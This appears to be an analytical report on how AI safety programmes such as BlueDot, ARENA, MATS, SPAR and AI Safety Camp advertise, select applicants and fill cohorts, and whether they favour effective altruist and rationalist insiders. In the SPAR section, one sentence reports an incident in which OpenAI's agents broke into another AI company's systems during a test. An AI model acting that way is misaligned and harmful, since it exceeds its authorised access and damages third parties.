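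The cost per click also varied with an advertisement's wording and pictures. BlueDot Impact compared its LinkedIn advertisements on this measure, excluding any with fewer than ten clicks. Those built around technical references did best, at $1.31 to $1.49. Those about AI risks or malfunctions cost $1.36 to $1.46 a click among technology workers interested in AI, but $1.63 to $1.87 among machine-learning professionals. An advertisement focused on community did worst, at $2.14, although it had been BlueDot's best performer in March. Viewers seem to have been readier to click on technical references than on an appeal to community, which fits an audience with no attachment to the field. Clicks are weak evidence, though, and BlueDot warns against reading much into small differences.

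#### Seven-tenths of an applicant

To judge what its advertising spending had achieved, BlueDot had to decide which applicants had come from an advertisement. It put a tag in each advertisement's link to record where a visitor had clicked, then compared the tag with what the applicant wrote on the form. If the two indicated different sources, BlueDot could divide the credit. In its own example, the tag shows that the applicant came from LinkedIn, and the applicant writes that they clicked on a LinkedIn advertisement but had already heard of the course from a friend. BlueDot then credits LinkedIn with 0.7 of an applicant.

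This is a reasonable way to manage an advertising budget, but it can't be used to count outsiders. Suppose ten people give the answer in BlueDot's example. BlueDot would credit LinkedIn advertising with seven applicants, even though all ten first heard of the course from a friend. If those friends were all effective altruists, there might be no outsiders among the ten.

The tags can both undercount and overcount applicants from advertisements. Someone who clicks on an advertisement but applies a fortnight later through a different link is not counted. If someone sends a tagged link to a friend who then applies, the friend is counted as having come from the advertisement. BlueDot used the form to correct some of these errors. The platforms' own counts were worse, because LinkedIn did not track applications from people in the European Economic Area and Twitter's tracking didn't work at all.

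Many applicants also wrote only "LinkedIn" on the form, which could mean an advertisement, a message or a post by an old classmate. BlueDot's staff disagreed about how to count them, so they asked. BlueDot Impact surveyed 125 people who had given this answer between mid-April and mid-July 2024, when applying for its AI safety and biosecurity courses, and 51 replied:

- 26 had seen a post that did not come from BlueDot's course accounts.
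- 15 had seen an advertisement, or a post from one of those accounts.
- 5 had found the course on LinkedIn in some other unpaid way, such as a certificate on somebody's profile.
- 1 had come through a job listing.
- 4 could not remember.

BlueDot concluded that advertising accounted for at least 32% of these applications (15 of the 47 people who remembered). "At least" is too strong, because 74 people never replied. The true share would be 12% if none of them had seen an advertisement, and far above 32% if most of them had.

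The 26 posts matter more than the 15 advertisements for judging how insular recruitment is. Over half of the people who remembered had found the course through somebody else's LinkedIn post, which is close to word of mouth, even though LinkedIn looks like the open internet in a list of sources. Some of those posts may have been by EA organisers and others by participants with no ties to EA, but the survey had no question about who wrote them.

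#### Who saw the advertisements

People working on AI safety also told BlueDot that they had seen its advertisements on Twitter and Reddit. BlueDot took this as a sign that it had found the right kind of technical audience, but conceded that it could suggest the opposite, since the advertisements were meant to reach people not yet in the field. The worry is fair, but these reports are poor evidence for it. People who already work in AI safety are the most likely to know somebody at BlueDot and mention an advertisement to them, so BlueDot was less likely to hear from people outside the field who had seen the same advertisements.

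Better evidence comes from the AI governance course of August 2024, which BlueDot had previously filled without paid advertising. According to BlueDot Impact's *Learnings from advertising on LinkedIn, Twitter & Politico (AI Governance)*, BlueDot used paid marketing to reach people "outside of our existing network". The course drew more than 1,100 applications, and paid marketing generated about 15% of the applicants BlueDot accepted. Advertising for a different course five months earlier had brought in hardly anyone. So BlueDot could find people it wanted through advertising once it had learned how to do it, although it did not report how many of them were outside its network. If it divided credit as it had in June, some of the 15% would also have heard of the course from a friend.

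BlueDot's August advertisements in Politico did poorly, although the political news outlet has an obvious audience for a governance course. BlueDot blamed its own design, which was cluttered and had text too small to read, so the result doesn't show that political professionals are uninterested. Another advertisement, which promised a certificate, got the cheapest clicks and applications, but BlueDot accepted few of the people who responded.

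The price of advertising is another obstacle, particularly for technical courses. BlueDot estimated, without a detailed analysis, that each click and each application for the June alignment course cost at least twice as much as for its biosecurity course. It thought this was because more advertisers compete for the attention of software and machine-learning professionals. Recommendations from friends cost BlueDot nothing, so organisers trying to limit spending have a reason to rely on people they already know.

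### What is known about BlueDot since 2024

BlueDot Impact does not appear to have published a similar breakdown for 2025 or 2026. More than half of its participants have joined since March 2024, and both its advertising and public interest in AI have changed a good deal, so the 35–40% figure is best treated as historical.

BlueDot still recruits through EA's own channels. In May 2026 the *Opportunities Board* of effectivealtruism.org listed BlueDot's Incubator Week, a programme for people who want to start AI safety projects. The board's entry for the *AI Governance Course [Self-Paced]* lists greater engagement with EA as one way the course could lead to impact, though that label may be the board's own. BlueDot probably still advertises as well, since the cookie notice on BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* page mentions measuring how advertisements perform. If so, it should have more recent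 data on how applicants hear about it than it has released.

BlueDot's chief executive, Dewi Erwan, also seems interested in groups that few people associate with AI safety. He is a mentor at MATS, and MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)* lists projects that a fellow might take on with him. One is to persuade a group such as elite military units, mathematics olympiad winners, or product managers at fast-growing startups to commit fully to AI safety. Recruiters would have to look well beyond EA conferences to reach at least the military units and product managers. But this is an idea for one fellow's project, and it would bring in small, highly selected groups rather than the general public.

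### ARENA's narrow channels

By contrast, ARENA says in its reports on rounds 6.0 and 7.0 that it "continued to advertise in relatively narrow channels", and it repeated this for 8.0, which ran in May and June 2026. Its examples are the 80,000 Hours job board, established AI safety channels such as Slack groups, and its own growing mailing list. It aims to reach mainly people who already have some familiarity with AI safety.

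ARENA's policy of recruiting narrowly follows from its first selection criterion, which is that a participant is likely to work on AI safety rather than on general AI development. ARENA uses this criterion because the skills it teaches are useful for both.

The three channels differ in how close they are to the older networks. A Slack group for AI safety mostly reaches people who have already found the field. A mailing list's readers are less predictable. ARENA puts its teaching materials online for free, so a programmer who came across the exercises might sign up without knowing anyone in those networks. The job board is open to anybody. When 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations about it, 45 gave usable answers, and among these, people from the board made up about 21% of the top candidates. More weak candidates also came through the board than in 2024. The board may now reach more people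 with no background in the field, or its regular users may just have been applying for more positions.

Applications to ARENA have grown, from about 330 for round 5.0, 280 for 6.0 and 370 for 7.0 to 571 for 8.0. The 8.0 total was about twice that for 6.0, although the form was open for only about two weeks, nearly a week less than for 7.0. Critics of the programmes could say that the same narrow channels may now reach more people, because the job board has more users and there are more alumni to spread the word. Defenders could say that news about AI may have led people with no connection to those channels to look for a course and find ARENA. ARENA does not seem to have published how applicants heard of it, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

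ARENA does not need to advertise more widely to fill its places, since it took 27 people from 571 applications. Wider advertising would mean more coding tests to run and more people to turn down, but it might also change who gets the places, which is what the critics care about.

### MATS, AI Safety Camp and SPAR

In 2023 MATS recruited mainly through AI safety and EA channels, but it has since advertised more widely. Before the summer 2026 round, Eric Dhan, who works on operations at MATS, sent the call for applications to Corpora, an academic mailing list for language researchers. This was sensible, since some language researchers complain that newcomers to AI safety ignore their field. He wrote that people "from a wide range of backgrounds" could contribute, and named mentors' employers, such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which readers would recognise even if they had never heard of EA.

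One email is weak evidence of a change in strategy, because MATS could have sent it with little effort. The email's link to the application page carried tags for the mailing list and the summer 2026 round, so MATS could have counted the people who came from Corpora. It may have tagged its links elsewhere the same way. No breakdown of MATS's applicants by source seems to be public, but MATS probably has at least part of the data.

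MATS's tenth cohort had 2,210 applicants, about twice as many as the seventh, according to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, an analysis of the programme's selection data. The share whose highest degree was a bachelor's had risen and the share with doctorates had fallen slightly, which the analysis describes as consistent with a broader applicant base. These figures cover only education, though, and don't show how many applicants had ties to effective altruist or rationalist networks.

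AI Safety Camp is the hardest to assess because it seems not to have published where it advertises or any figures on how people hear of it. Its small budget leaves little room for paid advertising. Project leads choose their own teams, so they have good reason to publicise their projects themselves. They will direct some of that publicity to friends and forums they already use, but a lead who works in law or hardware design could just as easily send it to colleagues outside AI safety.

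SPAR has had the most striking growth, with 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier (Kairos, 2026). Many applicants said recent events had triggered their interest. Kairos mentions Claude Mythos, a powerful model from the AI company Anthropic, and the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems during a test. Kairos says that many of the extra applications were weak, and that the number of strong ones also rose, but more slowly.

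The best recent evidence that people increasingly come to AI safety directly is that applications to SPAR rose by 150% in half a year. Even at CEA's loosest level of engagement, EA grew by only about 23% in the whole of 2025, so its growth alone can hardly explain the jump. Long-standing members of EA and rationalist networks could still account for some of it. Kairos has noticed people leaving university or well-paid jobs to move into AI safety because the problem feels more urgent, and these members may well feel the same urgency. People can also now produce a passable application with an AI model in a few minutes, which may have increased the number of weak applications.

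What triggered someone's interest is also separate from how they heard of SPAR. A student in Manila who was alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, for example, might have found SPAR through a search engine, a chatbot, 80,000 Hours, the EA opportunities board where SPAR has advertised, or a university group. Kairos doesn't say how many applicants came by each route. It also runs Pathfinder, its scheme for student groups, which has grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100, so some of SPAR's new applicants may have come through groups that Kairos supports.

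Kairos is building another route, the Talent Commons, which field-building organisations in the United States are piloting. It is a shared database of job applicants and people who have taken part in the organisations' programmes. People can see what it holds about them, add to it or opt out. Kairos hopes it will become the usual place to look for candidates for jobs and programmes, and that it might one day support a single application system for several research programmes. The database could help outsiders who have got into one programme, because employers and mentors could find them without knowing them personally. But it could make the field harder to enter for people who haven't yet applied to anything, if recruiters fill more places from the database and advertise fewer publicly.

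## Whether admission favours people from the older networks

Admission could favour people from effective altruist and rationalist networks in two ways. Selectors could prefer people they already know or whom their friends recommend. They could also apply the same test to everyone, such as whether an applicant takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously, and people from these networks could pass it more often. There is much more evidence about the tests, because the programmes publish a good deal about them and almost nothing about applicants' personal connections to selectors.

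### Commitment to reducing AI risk

ARENA, MATS and BlueDot all want applicants who care about reducing the risks from advanced AI and can do the work. ARENA's first criterion is the likelihood that someone will work on AI safety, and technical aptitude comes second. In its call for the ninth round, ARENA names three things it likes to see. One is technical, and the other two are that applicants "genuinely care about AI safety" and that they understand how they could best contribute to it.

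ARENA describes itself as "not a true entry-level AI safety programme", and its application form can take a newcomer a while. In a comment on the call for ARENA's seventh round, one applicant reported answering most of the questions in 10 minutes and then spending 160 minutes on the last, which involved a paper on stopping AI models from scheming (secretly working towards their own goals). The applicant read the paper, tried to run a follow-up experiment and cut the answer to fit the word limit. Someone who followed the research would probably have read the paper already. But the question seems mainly to test whether a person can understand research and think of a next step, which an outsider can do with a few hours to spare.

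ARENA's report on its eighth round gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another, out of about 570 applications. Either way, ARENA turned down around 94% of applicants. It doesn't report how many it rejected at each stage (the form, the coding test and the interview), so it isn't clear whether more people were rejected for lack of commitment or for weak coding.

MATS similarly says that the strongest candidates have "clear mission alignment", a record of research or relevant skill, and credible references. It explains that it has no financial stake in the AI industry and exists only to reduce catastrophic risks, so it doesn't want people who are just looking for a career in AI. Mission alignment doesn't require experience in AI safety, since an economist can know the arguments about AI risk without having worked on them. But MATS also advises people to improve their chances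 by "connecting with the AI alignment community", which in effect means that outsiders should join that community before they apply.

MATS's requirements also vary by stream. Its *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* describes a stream for mathematicians. The essential requirements are the mathematics of a strong undergraduate at a leading university, an ability to work on problems that nobody has yet stated precisely, and a possible interest in joining ARC full-time. They don't include experience in AI safety, so a theoretical physicist who has never heard of LessWrong could meet them. By contrast, MATS's *Summer 2026* recommends a stream on AI control (how to limit the harm an untrustworthy AI could do) to people already interested in AI safety, who ideally know the field's literature or tools.

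#### BlueDot's "path to impact"

BlueDot relies most on what applicants write about their plans. For the March 2024 alignment course, according to Jones, staff based most decisions on answers to three open questions and slightly preferred professionals to high-school students. They scored each application on several measures, then gave it an overall rating from "strong no" to "strong yes". They usually accepted people with either "yes" rating, along with some rated "neutral".

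BlueDot Impact's *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications* sorts the rejected applications for the next round, in June 2024, by their main fault. In 54%, the applicant was too vague about how the course would lead to a career that reduced AI risk, and in 35% the applicant had misunderstood what the course was for. Only about 10% fell short mainly because of the applicant's skills or achievements, or a poor description of them. BlueDot used a language model to sort the applications after it had made its decisions, and spot-checked the results. It gives no comparable figures for accepted applicants, some of whom may also have been vague.

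People from the older networks probably find it easier to write a convincing path to impact. 80,000 Hours centres on asking how one's career could do the most good, and BlueDot refers applicants who are planning a big career change to 80,000 Hours' guide. Some of BlueDot's invented examples of strong applicants also seem to have some connection to those networks. One is choosing between tackling global poverty and preventing an AI catastrophe, a very EA dilemma, and another helps to run a local AI safety group. Others have no obvious connection, such as a product manager at a health technology startup who has noticed that the AI Safety Institute is hiring and has spoken to a recruiter. Publishing the examples also helps outsiders more than insiders, who could have asked a friend what BlueDot wanted.

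The 35% who misunderstood the course are a more mixed group. BlueDot's example of a poor fit is an engineer who builds recommendation systems for clothing brands and wants to make them robust and unbiased. BlueDot would turn him away because he wants to apply known safety methods, and the course is about developing new ones. A data scientist who wants to invent ways of removing racial and gender bias from credit models is a "moderate fit". BlueDot would probably accept her if she had strong technical skills, but when places are short it prioritises people who focus on catastrophic risks.

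BlueDot gives priority to applicants who focus on catastrophic risks, on the grounds that these risks are more neglected than present harms relative to their scale and that other courses already cover present harms. Scale and neglect are two standard tests effective altruists use to choose a cause. The reasoning may be right, and someone with no ties to EA could accept it, but an applicant who thinks biased lending is more urgent still loses priority because of her views.

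*Avoid governance application mistakes* reports a similar pattern for BlueDot Impact's governance course, where a vague path to impact accounted for 37% of rejections, a misunderstanding of the course for 32%, an overcomplicated path for 17% and contradictory goals for 6%. BlueDot considers a lawyer who handles a bank's compliance with the EU's AI Act to be a poor fit, and one who regulates Google, Meta and OpenAI for the Irish government to be a good fit. Neither lawyer has any apparent ties to EA. They differ in how much influence their jobs give them over advanced AI.

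BlueDot's criteria appear to have stayed much the same. BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* warns that BlueDot rejects more than half of applicants and that the course doesn't teach corporate responsible AI. The course page, BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, addresses people who have read some essays, watched some talks and concluded that the companies building AGI have no serious plan for making it go well. It lists newcomers who want to make "big moves" as one of three target groups and says recent cohorts have included teachers, lawyers and community organisers. Applicants need to share BlueDot's concerns about AGI, but they can develop those concerns through essays and talks without knowing anyone in the older networks.

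### Selection by individual mentors

SPAR and AI Safety Camp let the people who will supervise the work choose the participants. SPAR tells applicants in its *Advice for applying* that each mentor decides differently and that SPAR staff don't choose whom to shortlist. Mentors of technical projects usually want coding and machine-learning skills, and mentors of policy projects want good writing. SPAR also welcomes backgrounds such as biology, philosophy or fluency in several languages. It advises applicants to name specific papers that guide their interests. This is easier for someone who already reads the field's research, though a newcomer can catch up on one topic in a week or two.

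In autumn 2025 SPAR accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Some of the difference may be because keener or better applicants send more applications. The most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. Famous mentors get the most applications, so an outsider who doesn't recognise the names may do better by accident. SPAR also puts a badge on projects with few applicants, which tells everyone what insiders might otherwise learn from friends.

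Of the five programmes, AI Safety Camp has perhaps the easiest criteria for an outsider to meet. For its 2024 edition, it wanted people who would consider trying a role in making future AI safe, could explain how they would contribute to a project, had some useful knowledge or skill, and could spare five hours a week. Many roles required some knowledge of AI safety, mathematics or machine learning, but the camp stressed that "definitely not all" did. The organisers helped review applications only when a project received too many to handle.

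AI Safety Camp has also come closest to openly allowing a preference for insiders. In one invitation, it told research leads that they could stay at the EA Hotel, a residence for people doing work that effective altruists value, and could give preference to team members able to join them there. It also warned them that the camp welcomed people from many communities and that selecting for affinity with EA might make them miss some applicants, but it left the decision to each lead.

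Neither SPAR nor AI Safety Camp seems to have published acceptance rates for people with and without ties to the older networks. Letting individual mentors choose participants makes favouritism easier, because nobody checks whether a mentor picked a friend of a friend. But it also means that an applicant rejected by one mentor can try another who sees AI risk differently, whereas a central panel with a narrow outlook would keep rejecting the same kind of person.

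### BlueDot's acceptance rates by source

BlueDot's March 2024 data offer the most direct comparison between applicants from the older networks and other applicants. BlueDot accepted 63% of applicants who had heard of the course through LessWrong and 58% of those who had heard of it through 80,000 Hours, but only 15% of those who came through Rational Animations' videos and 14% of those who came through LinkedIn advertisements.

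Jones thinks the first two groups probably did well because they were more likely to share BlueDot's framing of work on AI safety and to have thought about their path to impact. BlueDot didn't use the source when it scored applications, unless an applicant mentioned it in one of the main answers. If Jones is right, LessWrong readers scored higher because their answers were closer to what BlueDot was looking for.

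This explanation is plausible, especially given the reasons for rejection in the following round, but it is incomplete. People who came from Rational Animations had presumably seen videos about AI risk, so they should have known at least some of the framing, yet they were accepted about as rarely as people from LinkedIn. Perhaps many of them were younger or less qualified, or applied on a whim after one video. Someone who applies after years on a forum has usually thought harder about it than someone who saw a link under a video.

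The quality of the advertising probably mattered too. BlueDot says its LinkedIn campaign for this round was poor, and Jones's early analysis of the next round suggested that BlueDot did at least ten times better for each dollar spent on LinkedIn. The 14% may therefore reflect whom the advertisements reached more than how BlueDot treats strangers. Jones doesn't give the number of applicants behind any of the four rates, so one or two may be based on a few dozen people.

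The gap also looks smaller in the data on larger groups. People who found the course through a search engine were accepted at about the average rate. Jones's figures imply that people who came on someone's recommendation were accepted at about 1.4 times the rate of everyone else, a much smaller difference than the one between people who came from LessWrong and those who came from LinkedIn.

BlueDot may have rejected good people because it emphasised applicants' plans. Jones looked up a few rejected applicants and found some who were now working in AI safety or seriously trying to, and whom he thought BlueDot should probably have accepted. He doesn't say where they had heard of the course, so they might have been outsiders who didn't know how to describe a path to impact, or insiders who described one badly.

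### How MATS chose its fellows for summer 2026

The most detailed figures on admission to any of the five programmes come from MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses of MATS's selection data. It is unsigned, dated 10 May 2026 and not on MATS's own website. It appears to be a working document for planning the autumn round, and its text sometimes contradicts its tables. For example, according to the text, applicants with a referee in government did worse than others, but the table shows that they did better. The tables are therefore safer to rely on than the text.

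MATS's own pages list 120 fellows and 100 mentors for the summer cohort, which matches the document, and an acceptance rate of 4–7%, which is consistent with the 5.7% in the document's tables. MATS does not seem to have published the more detailed selection figures itself.

Summer 2026 was the first round in which MATS reviewed applications centrally before mentors saw them. In earlier rounds each stream had reviewed its own. The new process had three stages:

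1. Applicants described their background, experience and motivation and chose broad areas of research. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard.
2. Language models scored the remaining applications against set rubrics. In empirical research, the largest area, research skill counted for half of the total, technical ability for 35% and soft skills for 15%.
3. Applicants who scored well enough applied to particular streams, and each stream made a ranked list of the people it wanted. MATS sent offers to those near the top and put others on a waiting list.

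MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* starts from 2,203 people, after the removal of a few duplicate applications. The initial screen removed only about one in ten, leaving 1,991. Scoring then removed 60% of those, and 804 reached the third stage. Of these, 189 were ranked by at least one stream, and the other 76% were not ranked by any. In the end, 126 people received offers.

The second stage should make personal connections less useful, because a language model grades the applications and has no information about whom applicants know beyond what they submit, such as the organisations on their CVs. But the scoring did favour people who had already worked on similar problems. It multiplied the mark for research skill by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it was more distant.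 If two applicants got the same raw mark for everything, the one from a distant field would end up with a total 20% lower than the one with directly relevant experience. This is a preference for relevant experience rather than for EA ties, and it could disadvantage a particle physicist with years on LessWrong as much as one who had never heard of it. But AI safety is a young field, and much of the directly relevant experience comes from other safety programmes.

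#### Agreement about the risks

The application form asked people to put a number of AI risks in order. MATS then gave each person a theory-of-change score from 0 to 100 for how closely their order matched a reference ordering. (A theory of change is an account of how one's work is supposed to lead to a good result.) The higher the score, the more likely the applicant was to be on a stream's list, as MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* shows by dividing the applicants into fifths:

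| Applicants by theory-of-change score | Average score | Share ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

Applicants in the highest-scoring fifth were four times as likely to be ranked as those in the lowest, but streams ranked only about 15% of the top group. Roughly a fifth of all ranked applicants (about 40 people) came from the two lowest-scoring groups.

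Another measure of the link is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the score separates the two groups perfectly. The AUC for the theory-of-change score was 0.646. Among people who had reached the third stage, when mentors were making the choice, it was 0.612, so higher scores were still associated with success.

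It isn't clear how much of this was due to the score itself. The second-stage formula for empirical research doesn't include it, and it is uncertain whether the screening model or the mentors used it. Careful applicants may have read up on MATS before filling in the form, which could partly explain their agreement with the reference ordering, and careful people also tend to do better research.

Past involvement in AI safety was a much weaker predictor of who got ranked. MATS counted how many kinds of engagement with the field each applicant reported, such as a course or a research programme. The AUC for this count was 0.525, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. If selectors were mainly rewarding past involvement, the AUC should have been higher.

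The count is crude, however, because one serious research fellowship adds less to it than a short course and a reading group together. A fault in the form also made many applicants' answers about specific programmes and courses unreliable, so the data can't show whether particular ones helped. How long applicants had been involved predicted admission somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.597 among the 1,235 who gave a usable answer. This could be because mentors favour people they have met, or because people get better at research with practice.

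#### Referees

Applicants' ties to the field are easier to see in their referees. Each applicant could name up to two referees, and an AI model sorted the referees by where they worked. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who didn't.

| Type of referee | Applicants with one | Ranked by at least one stream | Share ranked |
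|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 49 | 19.6% |
| Government or policy organisation | 147 | 18 | 12.2% |
| Academic in AI or machine learning | 772 | 87 | 11.3% |
| Academic in social science, humanities or policy | 223 | 23 | 10.3% |
| AI industry | 324 | 33 | 10.2% |
| Academic in another science or engineering | 444 | 43 | 9.7% |
| Other industry | 296 | 13 | 4.4% |

(Someone with two referees can appear in two rows, and 76 applicants had a referee whom the model couldn't place.)

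The comparison with 7.2% exaggerates the advantage of having a referee at a safety organisation. MATS collected references at the second stage, so the group without such a referee includes many applicants who dropped out before giving any references, and almost none of them were ranked. Streams ranked about 8.9% of the applicants whose referees all worked elsewhere. Compared with that group, applicants with a safety referee were roughly twice as likely to be ranked, rather than almost three times.

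The base rates matter more for the charge of insularity. Only 49 of the 189 ranked applicants had a referee at a safety organisation, while 87 had one who was an academic in AI or machine learning. But people with a safety referee were over-represented, making up 11% of all applicants and 26% of those ranked.

If the 250 people with a safety referee had been ranked at the same 8.9% rate as other applicants with references, about 22 of them would have made a stream's list instead of 49. The difference is 27 people, or about one in seven of everyone ranked. The referee's employer can't explain the whole difference, because some of these applicants must have been better prepared. A researcher at a safety organisation who has supervised an applicant's project can give exactly the evidence that a MATS mentor wants.

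Having a referee at a safety organisation is also an imperfect sign of ties to the older networks. A data analyst with no such ties could join a SPAR project and name her mentor as a referee six months later. She would have gained that contact through a programme open to strangers. Conversely, a machine-learning professor who has spoken at EA conferences for years counts in the table as an academic. These figures don't show how many of the other 140 ranked applicants were outsiders.

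People with a referee from an industry other than AI have the lowest rate in the table, at 4.4%. Someone who has written software for an insurance company for ten years would probably name a manager there. She may do badly because she has little research to show, which would apply equally to a software engineer who reads LessWrong every day. So the figure fits the complaint about EA less well than the complaint that programmes pass over experienced people from unusual careers.

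#### Returning applicants

MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of people who had applied before (86 of 567) and 6.2% of first-timers (102 of 1,633). Most of the ranked applicants were still first-timers.

Returning applicants tended to get higher scores in the second stage, which explains part of the difference. But among people who reached the third stage, streams ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers, even though the two groups had almost the same average score (2.51 and 2.44). These percentages may be somewhat off, because the analysis gives two counts of applicants in empirical research at that stage: 791 in the sample used for the percentages and 638 in another table.

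This could mean that mentors prefer applicants they have already met, since some returning applicants had probably spoken to a mentor in an earlier round or met one since. But returning applicants may also have improved in ways that the scoring missed, or learned which streams suited them. People who did badly the first time and hadn't improved may not have reapplied. MATS encourages people to reapply and says it often accepts candidates who have tried many times.

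Returning applicants aren't necessarily insiders, either. The group would include someone with no ties to EA or the rationalist community who applied in 2025 and again in 2026. But reapplying favours people who can wait and who have friends to tell them that a first rejection is normal.

For its winter 2027 round, MATS has added a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning to the general application. MATS says the test needs no special preparation. This should suit outsiders better than questions about AI risk, although people who discuss probabilities as a hobby may find the test more familiar. Mentors still rank the applicants at the end, and MATS matches those rankings with the applicants' own preferences.

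### Shared views and network ties

BlueDot's acceptance rates and the MATS scores both suggest that applicants who share a programme's view of AI risk have a better chance of admission. This would show that the programmes select for membership of the older networks only if nearly everyone with that view was an insider and nearly every insider held it.

Applicants' views on AI risk don't reliably show whether they belong to the older networks. An effective altruist who works on animal welfare may think that AI risk gets too much attention, and would score badly on a test of agreement despite knowing many people in the field. A computer science student may reach the same conclusions as MATS after hearing a lecture and reading about the Hugging Face incident, without having met any effective altruists.

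Selecting applicants for their views on AI risk can favour insiders even if the selectors know nothing about anyone's ties. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 applicants are insiders, and that 80% of the insiders and 30% of the outsiders share the programme's view of AI risk. If the programme considers only those who share its view, 240 insiders and 210 outsiders remain, and the insiders' share rises from 30% to 53%.

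The same test excludes fewer outsiders as the view spreads. If 60% of the outsiders shared it, 420 of them would pass, and the insiders' share would fall to 36%. So a criterion that kept most outsiders out in 2022 might keep out far fewer in 2026, when AI risk is in the news every week. BlueDot's gap between LessWrong and LinkedIn dates from March 2024 and could well have narrowed since, though it could also have stayed the same if the LinkedIn applicants lacked a plan rather than concern about the risk.

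How a programme tests for shared views also matters. BlueDot's open questions let applicants make their own case, but favour those who know what sort of case BlueDot likes. The MATS score compares an applicant's ranking of the risks with a fixed answer, so it measures agreement rather than understanding. An applicant who copied the expected order from a friend would score higher than one who could explain why others put a certain danger first but had good reasons for putting it third.

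How far this evidence supports the critics depends on what worries them. There is little evidence that selectors prefer insiders to outsiders with the same skills and views, which is what critics would need to show that places go to friends of friends. Favouritism could explain why applicants with a safety referee or a previous application do better, but so could better preparation. AI Safety Camp and SPAR give individual leads and mentors freedom in choosing participants, which makes favouritism possible but doesn't show that it happens.

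Critics who worry about a shared outlook have a much stronger case, which hardly depends on the acceptance figures, because ARENA, MATS and BlueDot state openly that they look for people who share their concerns. A charity that exists to reduce catastrophic risks can reasonably ask whether its trainees want to reduce them. It is harder to justify a preference among people who all care about the harm AI may do but disagree about which harms come first. For example, a fictional data scientist described by BlueDot wants to do original research on making AI systems fairer. If places were short, her place would go to someone equally skilled who was more worried about losing control of AI.

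## Who ends up in the cohorts

A programme that selects for concern about AI risk could still fill its places with people from outside the effective altruist (EA) and rationalist networks, as long as enough of them share that concern. ARENA and MATS have published a good deal about the jobs, degrees, countries and gender of the people they attract. Information about how many of those people had ties to EA or the rationalist community before they applied is much harder to find, and their jobs and nationalities are a poor guide to those ties.

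### ARENA's sixth and seventh rounds

ARENA ran its sixth round in September and October 2025 with 27 participants. The seventh began the following January, and ARENA counted 29.

| | 6.0 | 7.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | 6 | 7 |
| Undergraduate or master's students | 7 | 6 |
| Current or recent doctoral students | 4 | 7 |
| AI safety or alignment researchers | 1 | 3 |
| Data scientists | 3 | 1 |
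| Cybersecurity practitioners | 1 | 1 |
| EA field-builders | none listed | 1 |
| Other | 5 | 4 |
| Women (all occupations) | 6 | 10 |

The occupations for 7.0 add up to 30, so ARENA may have counted one person twice.

Both cohorts were heavily technical, as one would expect after a coding test. The rise in doctoral students is probably smaller than it looks. In each round, seven people held or were working towards a doctorate in a technical field, so three of the seven in 6.0 had presumably graduated some time before and are listed in the table under their jobs. The clearer change was the fall in undergraduates, from four to one.

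The sixth round also had the wider age range, from an 18-year-old student to a 53-year-old who had worked in software, management consulting and academia. In the seventh, the vast majority were between their mid-twenties and early thirties. ARENA calls a large proportion of them mid-career software engineers, but only seven participants had worked as software engineers for a year or more. In older fields, few people are mid-career at 30.

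Participants in ARENA 6.0 came from the UK, the EU, the United States, Scandinavia, Israel, Kenya, Argentina, the Philippines and South Korea. The list for 7.0 adds Canada, Russia and Turkey and drops Kenya, Israel, the Philippines and South Korea. With fewer than 30 places per cohort, one person's decision can add or remove a country. The rise in women from 22% to 34%, which ARENA calls significant, amounts to four more women, and chance could easily produce a change of that size.

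The people who arrive also differ from the people ARENA picks. It selected 34 applicants for the seventh round, but nine couldn't attend, so it added four people who had impressed it in earlier rounds. ARENA attributes the absences to "personal circumstances" without further detail. Five weeks in London without pay must be harder for someone with children or an unsympathetic employer, so some of the older or more unusual recruits may drop out after being selected.

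### MATS

MATS's fifth cohort, in winter 2023–24, had 63 scholars. About 28% had a doctorate or were studying for one, 30% had or were taking a master's, 38% had at most a bachelor's degree or were still at college, and 3% had no college education. Almost half were students.

The most detailed figures for later cohorts cover applicants rather than fellows. They come from two of MATS's unsigned analyses of its selection data, one on education and the other, *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, on gender.

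| Cohort | Completed applications | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorate | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 1,184 | 44% | 32% | 20% | not collected |
| 7.0 | 878 | 38% | 34% | 24% | 24% |
| 8.0 | 1,454 | 36% | 33% | 27% | 27% |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | 35% | 36% | 28% | 29% |
| 10.0 | 2,210 | 35% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

(The last column is the share of women among applicants with a recorded gender, who made up between 54% and 62% of each round.)

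Applicants became more highly qualified up to the ninth cohort, with the share holding doctorates rising from 20% to 28% and the share with only a bachelor's degree falling. The doctoral share then dropped to 8%, which is hard to believe because it would mean that the number of applicants with doctorates halved, from about 360 to about 180, while total applications rose by 70%.

A gap in the data is a more likely explanation. The education levels for the tenth cohort add up to only 75%, which leaves out around 550 applicants. MATS also changed its question about current enrolment for that round, and a new set of answers on education may not have matched the old categories. If all the missing applicants had doctorates, the true share would be 33%, so the figures are compatible with either a rise or a fall.

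The table therefore does not really support the analysis's suggestion of a broader applicant base. The share of bachelor's degrees fell rather than rose, and the supposed decline in doctorates depends entirely on the doubtful figure for the tenth cohort.

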